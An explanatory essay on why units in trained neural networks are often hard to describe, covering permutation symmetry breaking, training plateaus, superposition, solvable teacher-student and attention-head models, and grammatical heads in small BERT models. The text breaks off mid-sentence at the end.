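# Why specialised parts of trained neural networks are often hard to describe in human terms

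## How identical units become different, and what it means to describe one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Most networks repeat the same small part many times within a layer. In the oldest designs that part is the neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Transformers, the architecture of current large language models, contain neurons and also attention heads, which select earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) and copy information from them. Some transformers also have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router that assigns each token to some of them. Neurons, heads and experts are all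 units, meaning that each is one of several parts with the same architecture.

Training, not the architecture, gives one unit a different job from its neighbours. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, try to describe what individual units end up doing. They can describe some units clearly. An induction head, for instance, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. But researchers often can't find such a description. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in the models they studied map cleanly onto one property of the input, but that this seems rare in large language models.

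### Why equal units stay equal

Take a layer of $m$ neurons whose outputs the network adds up:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the incoming weights and the bias of neuron $i$, $a_i$ is its outgoing weight, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Swapping neurons 1 and 2, along with their weights and biases, only reorders two terms of the sum, so the output stays the same for every input. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten neurons has 10!, or 3,628,800, orderings that compute the same function. Attention heads also have this property, because the layer adds their outputs, and so do experts, if the swap includes the router's weights for them.

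Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss (the measure of error) changes with that weight. For a single example with loss $\ell$,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,a_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,x ,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

The gradient for neuron $i$ depends only on that neuron's own weights and on quantities that all neurons share. Two neurons with equal weights therefore get equal gradients and remain equal after each update. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a hidden layer whose weights all start at the same constant. The layer behaves like a single neuron, however long training runs.

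Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each training step from a small random batch of examples, but this randomness doesn't make identical neurons different. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove for fully connected and convolutional networks that once two neurons in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, SGD never separates them, whatever the batches or learning rate. Both neurons receive the same batch, so the noise is the same for both.

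Identical units can become different only through randomness that affects each one separately. Dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, provides this, and so do tiny rounding differences in the hardware. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) tested whether hardware noise alone could separate the units in a network that began with identical features. The noise was unreliable, and in several runs the units separated too slowly for the network to recover fully within 200 passes through the data. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the simplest remedy is to draw every initial weight independently at random. A random draw practically never produces exactly equal neurons, because the weight settings that contain them form a set of measure zero, as *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) makes precise.

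### How a small difference grows

Networks with small random initial weights do start close to a symmetric state, and what happens near it explains a good deal about the shape of training. Let $\delta$ measure how far apart two neurons are along some direction in weight space. Swapping the neurons turns $\delta$ into $-\delta$ and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss near $\delta=0$ has no linear term:

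$$L(\delta)\approx L_0-\tfrac12\lambda\delta^2 .$$

Gradient descent in small steps then gives $d\delta/dt=\lambda\delta$, so $\delta(t)=\delta_0\exp(\lambda t)$. A positive $\lambda$ means the loss falls as the two neurons become more different. With $\lambda=1$ and an initial difference $\delta_0$ of 0.001, the difference reaches about 1 after $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ units of time.

| Time | Difference $\delta$ | Fall in loss, as a share of the fall at 6.9 |
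|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001% |
| 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 4.6 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 5.9 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 6.9 | 1 | 100% |

Two thirds of the way through, the loss has hardly moved, and about 86% of the fall comes in the last unit of time. On a graph, this looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop, even though $\delta$ grows at the same exponential rate throughout. The quadratic approximation breaks down as $\delta$ nears one, after which the curve levels out. Starting a thousand times closer to symmetry only doubles the time before the drop, to 13.8. This process, in which interchangeable units come to have different weights, is called symmetry breaking. Saad and Solla found it in 1995 in committee machines, which are two-layer networks with fixed output weights. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) recount in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* that Saad and Solla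 traced the plateau to an unstable symmetric point from which small asymmetries grow exponentially.

Whether the difference grows or shrinks depends on the sign of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is negative, the difference shrinks, and the symmetric state is stable against small disturbances. Symmetry breaking can then be prohibitively slow, according to *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026).

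Noise can also draw the neurons together, even when $\lambda$ is positive. Batch noise acts equally on identical neurons, so its effect on their difference is zero at $\delta=0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$. Chen and colleagues model this as $d\delta=\lambda\delta\,dt+\zeta\delta\,dB$, where $dB$ is random noise and $\zeta$ is its strength. The logarithm of $\delta$ then drifts at the rate $\lambda-\zeta^2/2$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\zeta=1.5$, the drift is $-0.125$, so the neurons move together even though the loss would fall if they moved apart. Higher learning rates and smaller batches strengthen the noise. Chen and colleagues also observe neurons collapsing towards identical copies in trained deep networks, and *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) contains a theorem to the effect that permutation symmetry tends to push neurons towards being copies. Training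 can therefore produce the duplicates that researchers find among trained units, so they need not mean that training failed to get started.

Growth away from a plateau isn't always exponential. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) study escape from a related state, where the weights of several layers are close to zero, with size $\varepsilon$. With two such layers, the waiting time grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as in the example above. With $r\ge 3$ such layers, it grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the waiting time is about 7 for two layers, 1,000 for three and 1,000,000 for four, up to constant factors. They also show that when the target consists of several features and the network has a single output, the network's overlaps with all the features grow together during this first escape, in fixed proportions. A sudden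 drop in loss is therefore weak evidence that different units have specialised in different features.

### Symmetry as a general account of learning in stages

Plateaus and drops occur in many kinds of network. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single explanation, hypothesising that training consists mainly of jumps between states with different amounts of symmetry. On this hypothesis, the same jumps also determine how complex the learned function is and how the network's layers build up abstract representations. The link to complexity rests on a theorem that a network in a symmetric state trains exactly like one with fewer parameters. Each broken symmetry releases some of the missing parameters.

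Symmetry breaking between two neurons can be measured by the squared distance between their original weights and the weights they would have if both sets were replaced by their average. The symmetry counts as broken when this distance passes a threshold, which was between 0.05 and 0.2 in the experiments. In a small network that started with an average pairwise distance of order $10^{-4}$ and learned to imitate another network, the times when symmetries broke coincided well with periods of fast learning.

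That is a correlation, in a network that began almost symmetric and could hardly have learned much without breaking the symmetry. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changes the network's symmetry directly. In ordinary image classifiers, the late-layer activations for all images of a class become nearly identical, which is called neural collapse. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a standard classifier, ResNet18, with its symmetries removed, the variation within classes no longer vanished. But this result concerns the final representation, not the plateaus. They also acknowledge that symmetry usually produces these phenomena only in combination with regularisation or noise, and that some of them may occur without symmetry.

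Existing proofs cover much less than the proposal claims. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists formal results for linear networks and some two-layer ones, and calls the whole course of training in deeper networks an open problem. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) points out that existing derivations for transformers need assumptions such as diagonal attention matrices and vanishingly small initial weights. Even if Ziyin and colleagues are right about everything, counting broken symmetries shows how many units differ but not what any of them responds to.

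### Differentiated, specialised, legible

According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), separate training runs often produce essentially the same set of features in a layer and differ mainly in which neuron carries which feature. In an ordinary symmetric layer, the initial weights determine this assignment. Neurons in the same position can therefore carry different features in different runs, so describing a neuron requires studying it after training.

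A unit can be described as differentiated, specialised or legible, and these are easy to confuse. A unit is *differentiated* if it differs from the other units in any way. It is *specialised* if it handles a particular part of the inputs or of the computation. It is *legible* if someone can use a short description in human terms to predict when it acts and what it does on new inputs.

Random initial weights make every unit different before training begins, but none is specialised yet, and units can remain different but unspecialised for some time. In the wide committee machines that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the neurons differ from the first step, but they initially lower the loss collectively, and individual neurons match individual features of the target only later.

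A specialised unit may be hard to describe because people have no name for what it does. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which might detect a chemical structure that matters for folding but that no chemist yet understands. A unit may also be hard to describe because no simple rule separates the inputs it handles from the rest. Suppose an expert receives exactly those tokens for which a weighted sum of 4,000 activations exceeds some threshold. This set of tokens is well defined, but describing it accurately requires listing 4,000 weights, and a summary like "mostly verbs" will be wrong on new text to the extent that the weights don't correspond to grammar.

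A unit can be legible without having the other properties. For example, two neurons with identical weights might both fire only on commas and raise the probability of "and". Each is as legible as a unit can be, even though they are not differentiated from each other.

### Why some axes have no meaning to find

Describing a neuron assumes that a single neuron is a sensible thing to describe. Its activation is one coordinate of the layer's activation vector, and different axes would give different coordinates for the same vector. Whether the axes defined by the neurons are special depends on which changes of axes would leave the network's function the same.

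Some layers have no nonlinear function, such as a word embedding, which assigns each word a vector. Multiplying the vectors by any invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read them by its inverse $M^{-1}$, can change the coordinates but not what the network computes. Since $M$ can be any rotation, the network has rotational symmetry. Elhage and colleagues argue that this symmetry leaves no reason to expect any one axis to carry a meaning, although particular directions still may.

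An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. If two neurons have inputs $(1,-1)$, ReLU turns these into $(1,0)$. Swapping the inputs, applying ReLU and swapping back also gives $(1,0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees instead gives $(\sqrt2,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. Because the result is unaffected by swapping the neurons but changes under rotation, the neuron axes are the ones on which the network acts. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reserves the word "neuron" for values that come directly after an elementwise nonlinearity. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons, but they often don't.

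In an attention head, the score for matching one token to another depends only on the product of two weight matrices. As Ziyin and colleagues note, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the score unchanged, so the individual dimensions used in matching have no special status. The head as a whole does have an identity, because it applies a nonlinear function to its own scores to produce its own attention pattern.

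The residual stream is the running vector to which every transformer layer adds its output, and no elementwise nonlinearity acts on it. For transformers with a common form of normalisation, *ARO* (2026) shows that rotating all the matrices that touch the stream together leaves the function exactly unchanged, so one would expect the stream's axes to be arbitrary. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 language models. For each axis of one model, they used some of their sentences to find the best-correlated axis of another, and measured the correlation on the rest. Then they rotated the axes at random and repeated the procedure. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the random ones, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they could find gave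 a far higher correlation than either.

So the axes are slightly better than arbitrary, and most of the gap appears during training. A likely cause is Adam, a widely used training method that scales the step for each weight separately and so treats the given axes as special. Tanaka and Kunin (2021) show in *Noether's Learning Dynamics* that plain gradient descent respects rotational symmetry, but other learning rules need not. A gap of 0.02 is weak support for reading the residual stream axis by axis, and de Varda and colleagues add that a privileged axis can still mix several unrelated things.

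### Features and superposition

The things an axis can mix are called features. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude any chemistry AlphaFold may have learned that people don't yet understand. The third, which they adopt with some reservations, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. For most purposes, it is enough to define a feature more loosely as a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations.

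A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Suppose each pair of feature directions overlaps by 0.05. Reading off one feature while another is active at strength 1 gives an error of 0.05, which a nonlinearity can filter out. If twenty others are active at once and their errors add, the error is as large as the signal. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Elhage and colleagues saw it appear in their toy model as they made the features sparser.

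If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, some neurons have to respond to several features. But finding such polysemantic neurons doesn't prove that the layer is in superposition. If a layer of two neurons stores two features in directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons are polysemantic without any superposition.

If the meaningful directions don't coincide with neurons, one can search for those directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to rebuild the original vector accurately, with a penalty for using many directions at once. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature and, like a neuron, still needs an accurate description.

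### How to test a description

The most direct way to test a description of a unit is to use it to predict the unit's activations. A person or a language model reads the passages on which the unit was most active, writes a description, and uses it to guess the unit's activations on unseen text. The score is how closely the guesses match the measured activations. It can mislead when the test passages, like the ones used to write the description, are chosen because they activate the unit strongly. If a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens of a sample, and the 50 strongest activations all fall on French legal phrases, "French legal text" will predict the strongest activations on new text very well, but the other 950 activations may have nothing to do with French or law.

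Probing goes in the opposite direction, from a property to the units. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and trains a simple classifier to detect it from the activations of one neuron or a few. A good score shows that the information is present, but the particular neuron may have little to do with it. A layer has thousands of axes, and some axis will usually correlate with the property because of the layer as a whole. In de Varda and colleagues' rotation test on the residual stream, the best original axis for linguistic properties beat the best randomly rotated one by only 0.018 to 0.054 in average correlation. A probing score needs a comparison like this before it can be used as evidence about a particular neuron.

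Neither test measures what the unit does, which is the second half of legibility. Researchers study this with ablation. They remove a unit's output, or replace it with an average or with its value on another input, and see what the network does worse. Duplicate units can make the results misleading. Suppose two identical neurons each add 1 to a sum, and a later step fires whenever the sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both disables the step. Ablating units together would reveal this, but a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs to test.

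## Solvable models in which units separate with or without finding the true features

A description of a trained unit is hard to check when nobody knows which features the network should have found. Theorists avoid this by choosing the features first and generating the training data from them. They can then measure how closely each trained unit matches each chosen feature. In several of these models, units start to differ from one another before any has found a feature of its own.

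### Students and teachers

In the standard set-up, a network with fixed random weights, called the teacher, labels random inputs, and another network, the student, learns from the labelled examples. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, study the case where both are committee machines with $K$ hidden units and $N$ inputs. Let $B_j$ be the weight vector of teacher unit $j$ and $J_i$ that of student unit $i$. All these vectors have length $\sqrt N$, so the overlap

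$$R_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\,J_i\cdot B_j$$

is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if the student unit has copied the teacher unit, and 0 if the two are perpendicular, as random vectors in a space of many dimensions nearly are.

Biehl and colleagues assume that the student's units all stand in the same relation to the teacher, which leaves three numbers to track. Each student unit has overlap $R$ with one teacher unit, its partner. It has overlap $S$ with every other teacher unit and overlap $C$ with every other student unit. The units are specialised if $R>S$ and unspecialised if $R=S$. For hidden units with a particular S-shaped response, the average error on new inputs is

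$$\varepsilon=\frac13+\frac{K-1}{\pi}\left[\arcsin\frac C2-2\arcsin\frac S2\right]-\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac R2 .$$

An untrained student has $R=S=C=0$ and an error of 1/3. A perfect one has $R=1$ and $S=C=0$, and its error is zero.

### Low error before any unit has a role

When $K$ is large and examples are few, the student settles into a state where $R=S=1/K$ and $C$ is close to zero. The student units are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random vectors would be, but each resembles every teacher unit equally. The error in this state approaches $1/3-1/\pi\approx 0.015$, less than 5% of the error at the start. The student has therefore learned most of the task, even though no unit has a distinct role to describe.

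This works because, with these overlaps, the student's weight vectors add up to the same vector as the teacher's. If the hidden units' response were a straight line, the output would depend only on that sum, and the student would already match the teacher exactly. The real response is close to a straight line for small inputs, so the remaining error comes only from the curvature. Removing that error requires individual student units to match individual teacher units.

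The student's hidden units need more data to specialise. Biehl and colleagues' calculation is exact only when training is very noisy, and extra examples must compensate for the noise. They therefore measure data by $\alpha$, the number of examples per student weight multiplied by $\beta$, which is small when the noise is strong. With two hidden units, the student is unspecialised below $\alpha\approx 23.7$. Above this value, $|R-S|$ grows continuously from zero, at first in proportion to the square root of the distance from the threshold. With three or more hidden units, the change is abrupt, and specialised and unspecialised states coexist over a range of $\alpha$.

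| Hidden units | Specialised state first appears | Specialised state becomes the preferred one | Unspecialised state stops being stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Very many | 61.0 | 69.1 | $4\pi K$ |

With $K=100$, the last entry is about 1,257, or 18 times the amount of data at which specialisation becomes preferable. Between those two amounts, a student that starts out unspecialised can stay that way, even though a much better arrangement of its units exists. So a lack of specialised units is poor evidence that the data contain no features to specialise in. Simulations at more moderate noise, with two and four hidden units, showed the same two kinds of state. But the student in this model has a large advantage over real networks, because it has exactly as many units as the teacher and its weight vectors already have the right length.

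Specialisation also takes time, even when data are unlimited. In analysing the plateau, Saad and Solla derived equations for how the overlaps change when a network sees each example only once. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, applied this method to two student units and two teacher units. Under ordinary gradient descent, the student units approach a point where they are identical and point halfway between the two teacher vectors. This is the best solution for a student with only one distinct unit. The plateau near this point lengthens roughly as $\kappa^{-3}$, where $\kappa$ is the angle between the teacher vectors, so halving the angle makes it about eight times longer.

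Inoue and colleagues found almost no plateau when they used natural gradient descent with a small learning rate, however similar the teacher units were. This method rescales each training step according to how strongly the weights affect the network's predictions. Although it can remove the delay, it can't make up for missing data, so the value of 46.6 for five units would stay the same. That value depends on which state best fits the available examples.

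### Two units that differ and match neither pattern

Hou, Wong and Huang (2019), in *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning*, study the same question without labels. Their model is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns a probability to every possible data vector. Its visible units hold the data and connect only to a layer of hidden units, which connect only to the visible units. The model has two hidden units, each with a pattern of $N$ weights, where each weight is either $+1$ or $-1$. A teacher machine with two true patterns generates the data, and a student machine infers the patterns by Bayes' rule.

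The overlap $q$ between the true patterns strongly affects how much data the student needs before it learns anything. At the noise level that Hou and colleagues use for their main results, the threshold is 1 sample per visible unit for $q=0$, 0.596 for $q=0.3$ and 0.334 for $q=0.8$. Below the threshold, the student's patterns are no better than guesses. As the data increase beyond it, the student passes through three phases:

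- **Identical units.** Both student units have the same inferred pattern, which reflects what the two true patterns have in common.
- **Different units, no match.** The student units begin to differ at the positions where the true patterns differ, but each still overlaps equally with both true patterns.
- **One unit per pattern.** Each student unit overlaps more with one true pattern than with the other, and approaches it as the data increase.

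Two student units can differ in the right places without each matching a different true pattern. Suppose two true patterns have 20 positions, agree at 12 and differ at 8, so that their overlap is $(12-8)/20=0.2$. One student unit has the correct values at the 12 shared positions. At the other 8, it matches the first true pattern in 4 places and the second in 4. The other student unit also has the correct values at the shared positions, but at each of the other 8 it matches whichever true pattern the first unit does not. Each student unit then agrees with each true pattern at 16 positions and disagrees at 4, an overlap of 0.6. The student units overlap with each other by 0.2, exactly as the true patterns do.

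Each student unit follows one of the two patterns at some positions and the other pattern at the rest, so describing it accurately would require specifying which pattern it follows at each position. Comparing the student units only with each other would not reveal this problem, because they are as distinct as they should be. In the terms of the previous section, they are differentiated but not specialised, and more data would fix this.

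The thresholds come from a calculation for infinitely large networks, which agreed well with an inference algorithm run on networks with 200 visible units. To average over all possible datasets, the calculation uses several imagined copies, or replicas, of the student that learn from the same data. It assumes that every pair of replicas is related in the same way, which is called replica symmetry. This assumption often holds, but Hou and colleagues don't prove it here.

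### Attention heads that look for one token

Attention heads can go through similar stages. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, give a layer of heads a simple task. Each input is a sequence of $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal

$$\hat k=\sum_f \theta_f\,k_f^*,$$

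where the vectors $k_f^*$ are fixed features and the strengths $\theta_f$ vary from sequence to sequence. The layer has to output the token that contains the signal. Each head $h$ has one trainable vector $k_h$ and gives token $X_\ell$ the score $k_h\cdot X_\ell$. The softmax function turns a head's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens. The layer's output is the plain average over its heads.

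In the simplest version there are two features. The first always has strength $\sqrt2$, while the second has strength $+\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ at random. A head with vector $k_1^*+k_2^*$ gives the relevant token an average score of 2.8 when the sign is positive, but 0 when it is negative, the same average as pure noise. A head with vector $k_1^*-k_2^*$ covers the other half of the sequences, so the layer needs two heads with opposite overlaps on the second feature. Each head would be easy to describe as a detector of one of the two possible signals, even though it combines both planted features.

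When the average signal isn't zero, all the heads first move towards it, within a time that doesn't depend on $D$. In this version they all align with the constant feature, since the flipping feature averages to zero and gives them no common push at this stage. They specialise only after a time of order $\log D$, because a random starting vector has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt D$ with any given direction, and that overlap has to grow exponentially before it matters. In a simulation with $D=10{,}000$, the heads began to learn the constant feature at a time of about 1 and to separate at about 10. Learning the constant feature takes on the order of $D$ sequences, and specialising on the order of $D\log D$.

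When there are more features, the heads learn them in decreasing order of how much their strengths vary. As standard softmax heads begin to learn a feature, about half move towards it and half away from it, and this split is independent of the splits on features already learned. With three features and eight heads, the heads end up at the eight combinations $\pm k_1^*\pm k_2^*\pm k_3^*$. The layer as a whole contains every feature, but each head responds to all three instead of taking one. The final arrangement depends on the initial weights, and some heads that first move to the wrong side of a split cross over later in training.

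The heads are easier to interpret under a different normalisation, which Sagitova and colleagues call Bayes-softmax. It divides each head's scores by a total taken over all the heads, so a head with low scores on a sequence contributes little to the output. Heads trained this way tend to align with single features. The same contrast appeared when they replaced the artificial signals with images of handwritten digits and trained ten heads to detect them. Standard softmax heads learned blends of several digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned recognisable digits. The data and training procedure were the same, so the difference came from the formula that combines the heads.

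That formula also determines what happens to redundant heads, which are common in real transformers too. A standard softmax head has to distribute a total weight of one over the tokens, even when none of them matches its vector, so on such sequences it adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues prove that if signals come in opposite pairs, the error of the standard layer can't fall to zero, whatever its weights. Giving each head a fixed output strength doesn't solve this, because the heads that should contribute little change from one sequence to the next. In related models where attention performs regression, surplus heads are harmless, so the harm depends on the task. Unlike a real transformer, the model has only one layer, no residual stream and no matrix that transforms what the heads copy. In a full network, later parts could remove some of the noise.

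### Heads that differ only by fitting noise

This model is trained on fresh data at every step, so memorising examples can't help a head. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, study the same attention layer with a fixed dataset of $N$ sequences. They ask which weights minimise the training error plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, and how those weights change with $\alpha=N/D$. For two heads and a flipping feature, they find three phases.

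| Phase | Overlaps with the constant feature | Overlaps with the flipping feature | Distance between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Equal | Zero | Zero |
| Symmetry broken, unspecialised | Equal | Zero | Above zero |
| Specialised | Equal | Opposite | Above zero |

In the middle phase, the heads' vectors differ only in directions perpendicular to both planted features. In any finite set of sequences, the relevant tokens will by chance point slightly in some directions that carry no signal, and a head can reduce the training error by shifting its vector in those directions. When the two heads' vectors shift differently, the heads attend to different tokens, and a researcher might well mistake this for a division of labour. The difference doesn't help on new sequences, and any description of what separates the two heads would apply only to the dataset they were trained on.

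The noise-fitting phase appears only if the penalty on large weights is weak. With $\lambda=0.2$ and feature strengths $\nu_1=0.1$ and $\nu_2=2$ (the squares of the values of $\theta$), the heads go straight from the symmetric phase to the specialised one as the dataset grows. With $\lambda=0.065$ and strengths of 0.5 and 2, they pass through the noise-fitting phase first. Where fitting noise minimises the training objective, the heads need more data before they specialise and find the flipping feature.

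These results also assume replica symmetry. Catteau and colleagues say this assumption needs particular scrutiny when $\lambda$ is small, which is where the noise-fitting phase occurs. In support, they report that direct training from random weights, with $D=6{,}000$, produced the overlaps that the theory predicts. This is fairly good evidence that the phase exists, though its exact boundaries could still change.

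In another version of the task, every feature's strength varies around zero, so the heads have nothing easy to learn first. Their error on new sequences initially rises with more data because they fit noise. They recover the strongest feature beyond a critical dataset size, the next strongest beyond a larger one, and so on. Catteau and colleagues compare these thresholds with those of the best possible estimator, which recovers a feature of variance $\nu$ once $\alpha\nu^2>1$. For two features with variances of 5 and 4, this gives $\alpha=0.04$ and $\alpha=0.0625$, or 160 and 250 sequences when $D=4{,}000$. The attention layer needs more data than this to recover either feature. A dataset can therefore contain enough information to identify a feature even though the heads trained on it have not learned that feature at all.

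"Recovering" a feature here means only that some heads overlap with it. A layer can pass every threshold in the cascade and still have heads that each mix several features, as the standard softmax heads did when trained on fresh data.

The cascade over dataset sizes resembles the stages that networks go through over training time, and in one limit the two have the same cause. Let $m$ be the heads' overlap with the first feature, and let $C$ measure how sharply the loss falls as $m$ moves away from zero. For a fixed dataset with a strong penalty, the training objective near $m=0$ is, up to a constant,

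$$\tfrac12(\lambda-\alpha C)\,m^2 ,$$

so the heads gain by aligning with the feature once $\alpha>\lambda/C$. With fresh data at each step, $m$ grows exponentially at the rate $C$ and becomes noticeable after a time of about $\log(\sqrt D/\eta)/C$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the initial weights. Doubling $C$ halves both the data and the time required. The match is exact only for the first feature, with a very strong penalty and very small initial weights. A strong penalty rules out noise-fitting, so the differences that come from memorising a sample have no counterpart on the side of training time.

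### The same question in a language model

Catteau and colleagues also looked for a data threshold in a real language model. BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words, and earlier work had found that some of its heads link words according to grammar. The team trained small BERT models, with 4 layers of 8 heads, on datasets of between 1,000 and 60,000 text sequences, using five random seeds per size. Every run lasted 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, so training used each sequence about 2,560 times with the smallest dataset and about 43 times with the largest. The team evaluated each model at the point in training where its error on held-out text was lowest.

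To measure grammatical heads, they used 1,000 newspaper sentences in which annotators had marked each word's grammatical parent, such as the noun that "the" belongs to. For each head, they checked how often the strongest attention link from a word led to its parent, and did the same for links in the opposite direction. The score is the highest accuracy that any head in the model reached in either direction.

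This score rose sharply, and the error on held-out text changed abruptly, over the same limited range of dataset sizes. Models trained on small datasets overfitted early and never showed the sudden improvement in grammatical attention that models trained on large datasets did. The small-data models had just as many training steps, which suggests that they lacked information. The pattern held at four learning rates, although the critical dataset size shifted somewhat with the learning rate. Catteau and colleagues attribute this shift to their choice of an early checkpoint. They also point out that no experiment on a finite network can establish a true phase transition.

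The four most common grammatical relations, which include the links between nouns and their determiners and between verbs and their subjects, all emerged in the heads at about the same dataset size. The solvable model would predict different sizes if grammatical relations were like planted features of unequal strength. Catteau and colleagues suggest that the trained model acquires the relations in a coordinated way. The mismatch isn't very surprising, because planted features are statistically independent of one another, while grammatical relations occur together in the same sentences. Catteau and colleagues did find a cascade in an artificial task where the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions of unequal importance. As the dataset grew, the trained network used more of the groups.

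The grammar score is also less informative about individual heads than the overlaps in the solvable models. It is the best of 64 combinations of head and direction, so it could rise while most heads remained hard to describe. It tests where a head attends, but not what the network would lose without that head. Many words stand next to their grammatical parents, so a head that only attended to a neighbouring word would get some links right. In the solvable model, checking the head's overlap with the planted feature can rule out this alternative, but BERT has no list of true features to check against.

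The solvable attention models also have ample dimensions for all their features, unlike most trained networks. Their calculations keep the number of features fixed while the dimension $D$ grows without limit, so the features are nearly perpendicular. The standard softmax heads still mixed features, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause the mixing.

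## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Neurons in trained networks often mix features too, and the mixtures can look odd. In 2017, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) recounts. Polysemantic neurons like this one have at least two causes. A layer may have too few neurons for all the features worth representing, or two features may end up on the same neuron by accident while other neurons are free.

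### Too many features for the space

Elhage and colleagues isolated the first cause in a small network that squeezes $n$ features into $m$ numbers, with $m<n$, and then tries to recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the reconstruction error

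$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. In a real network, importance would correspond to how much a feature helps with the task.

Without the final ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference between features whose directions overlap. With two features of importance 1 and a single dimension, storing only one feature gives a loss of 1 for the missing feature, while storing both in opposite directions gives a loss of 2 because each interferes with the other. A linear network never reduces its loss by storing more features than it has dimensions.

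The ReLU makes some of this interference harmless. With $W=(1,-1)$ and no bias, an input that contains only the first feature gives $h=x_1$. The network then correctly outputs $x_1$ for the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)=0$ for the second. Errors occur only when both features are active, when each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. If each feature is active in a fraction $p=1-S$ of inputs, the expected loss is $p^2/3$. A network that stores one feature and always outputs the average for the other has an expected loss of $p/3-p^2/4$.

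| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Loss when storing one feature | Loss when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 57% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The two losses are equal at $p=4/7$, or about 57%. At that point, the better of the two weights for the second feature jumps from 0 to $-1$. A less important feature has to be rarer before it is worth storing. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the switch comes at 16%. Elhage and colleagues saw a similarly abrupt switch in trained networks when they varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature.

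With more features, the directions form regular shapes. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a pentagon. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, so the network learns a small negative bias that cancels most of this interference. If one of the five features becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changes to two pairs of opposite directions, and the network drops the fifth feature.

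Elhage and colleagues measure how much space each feature gets by its dimensionality,

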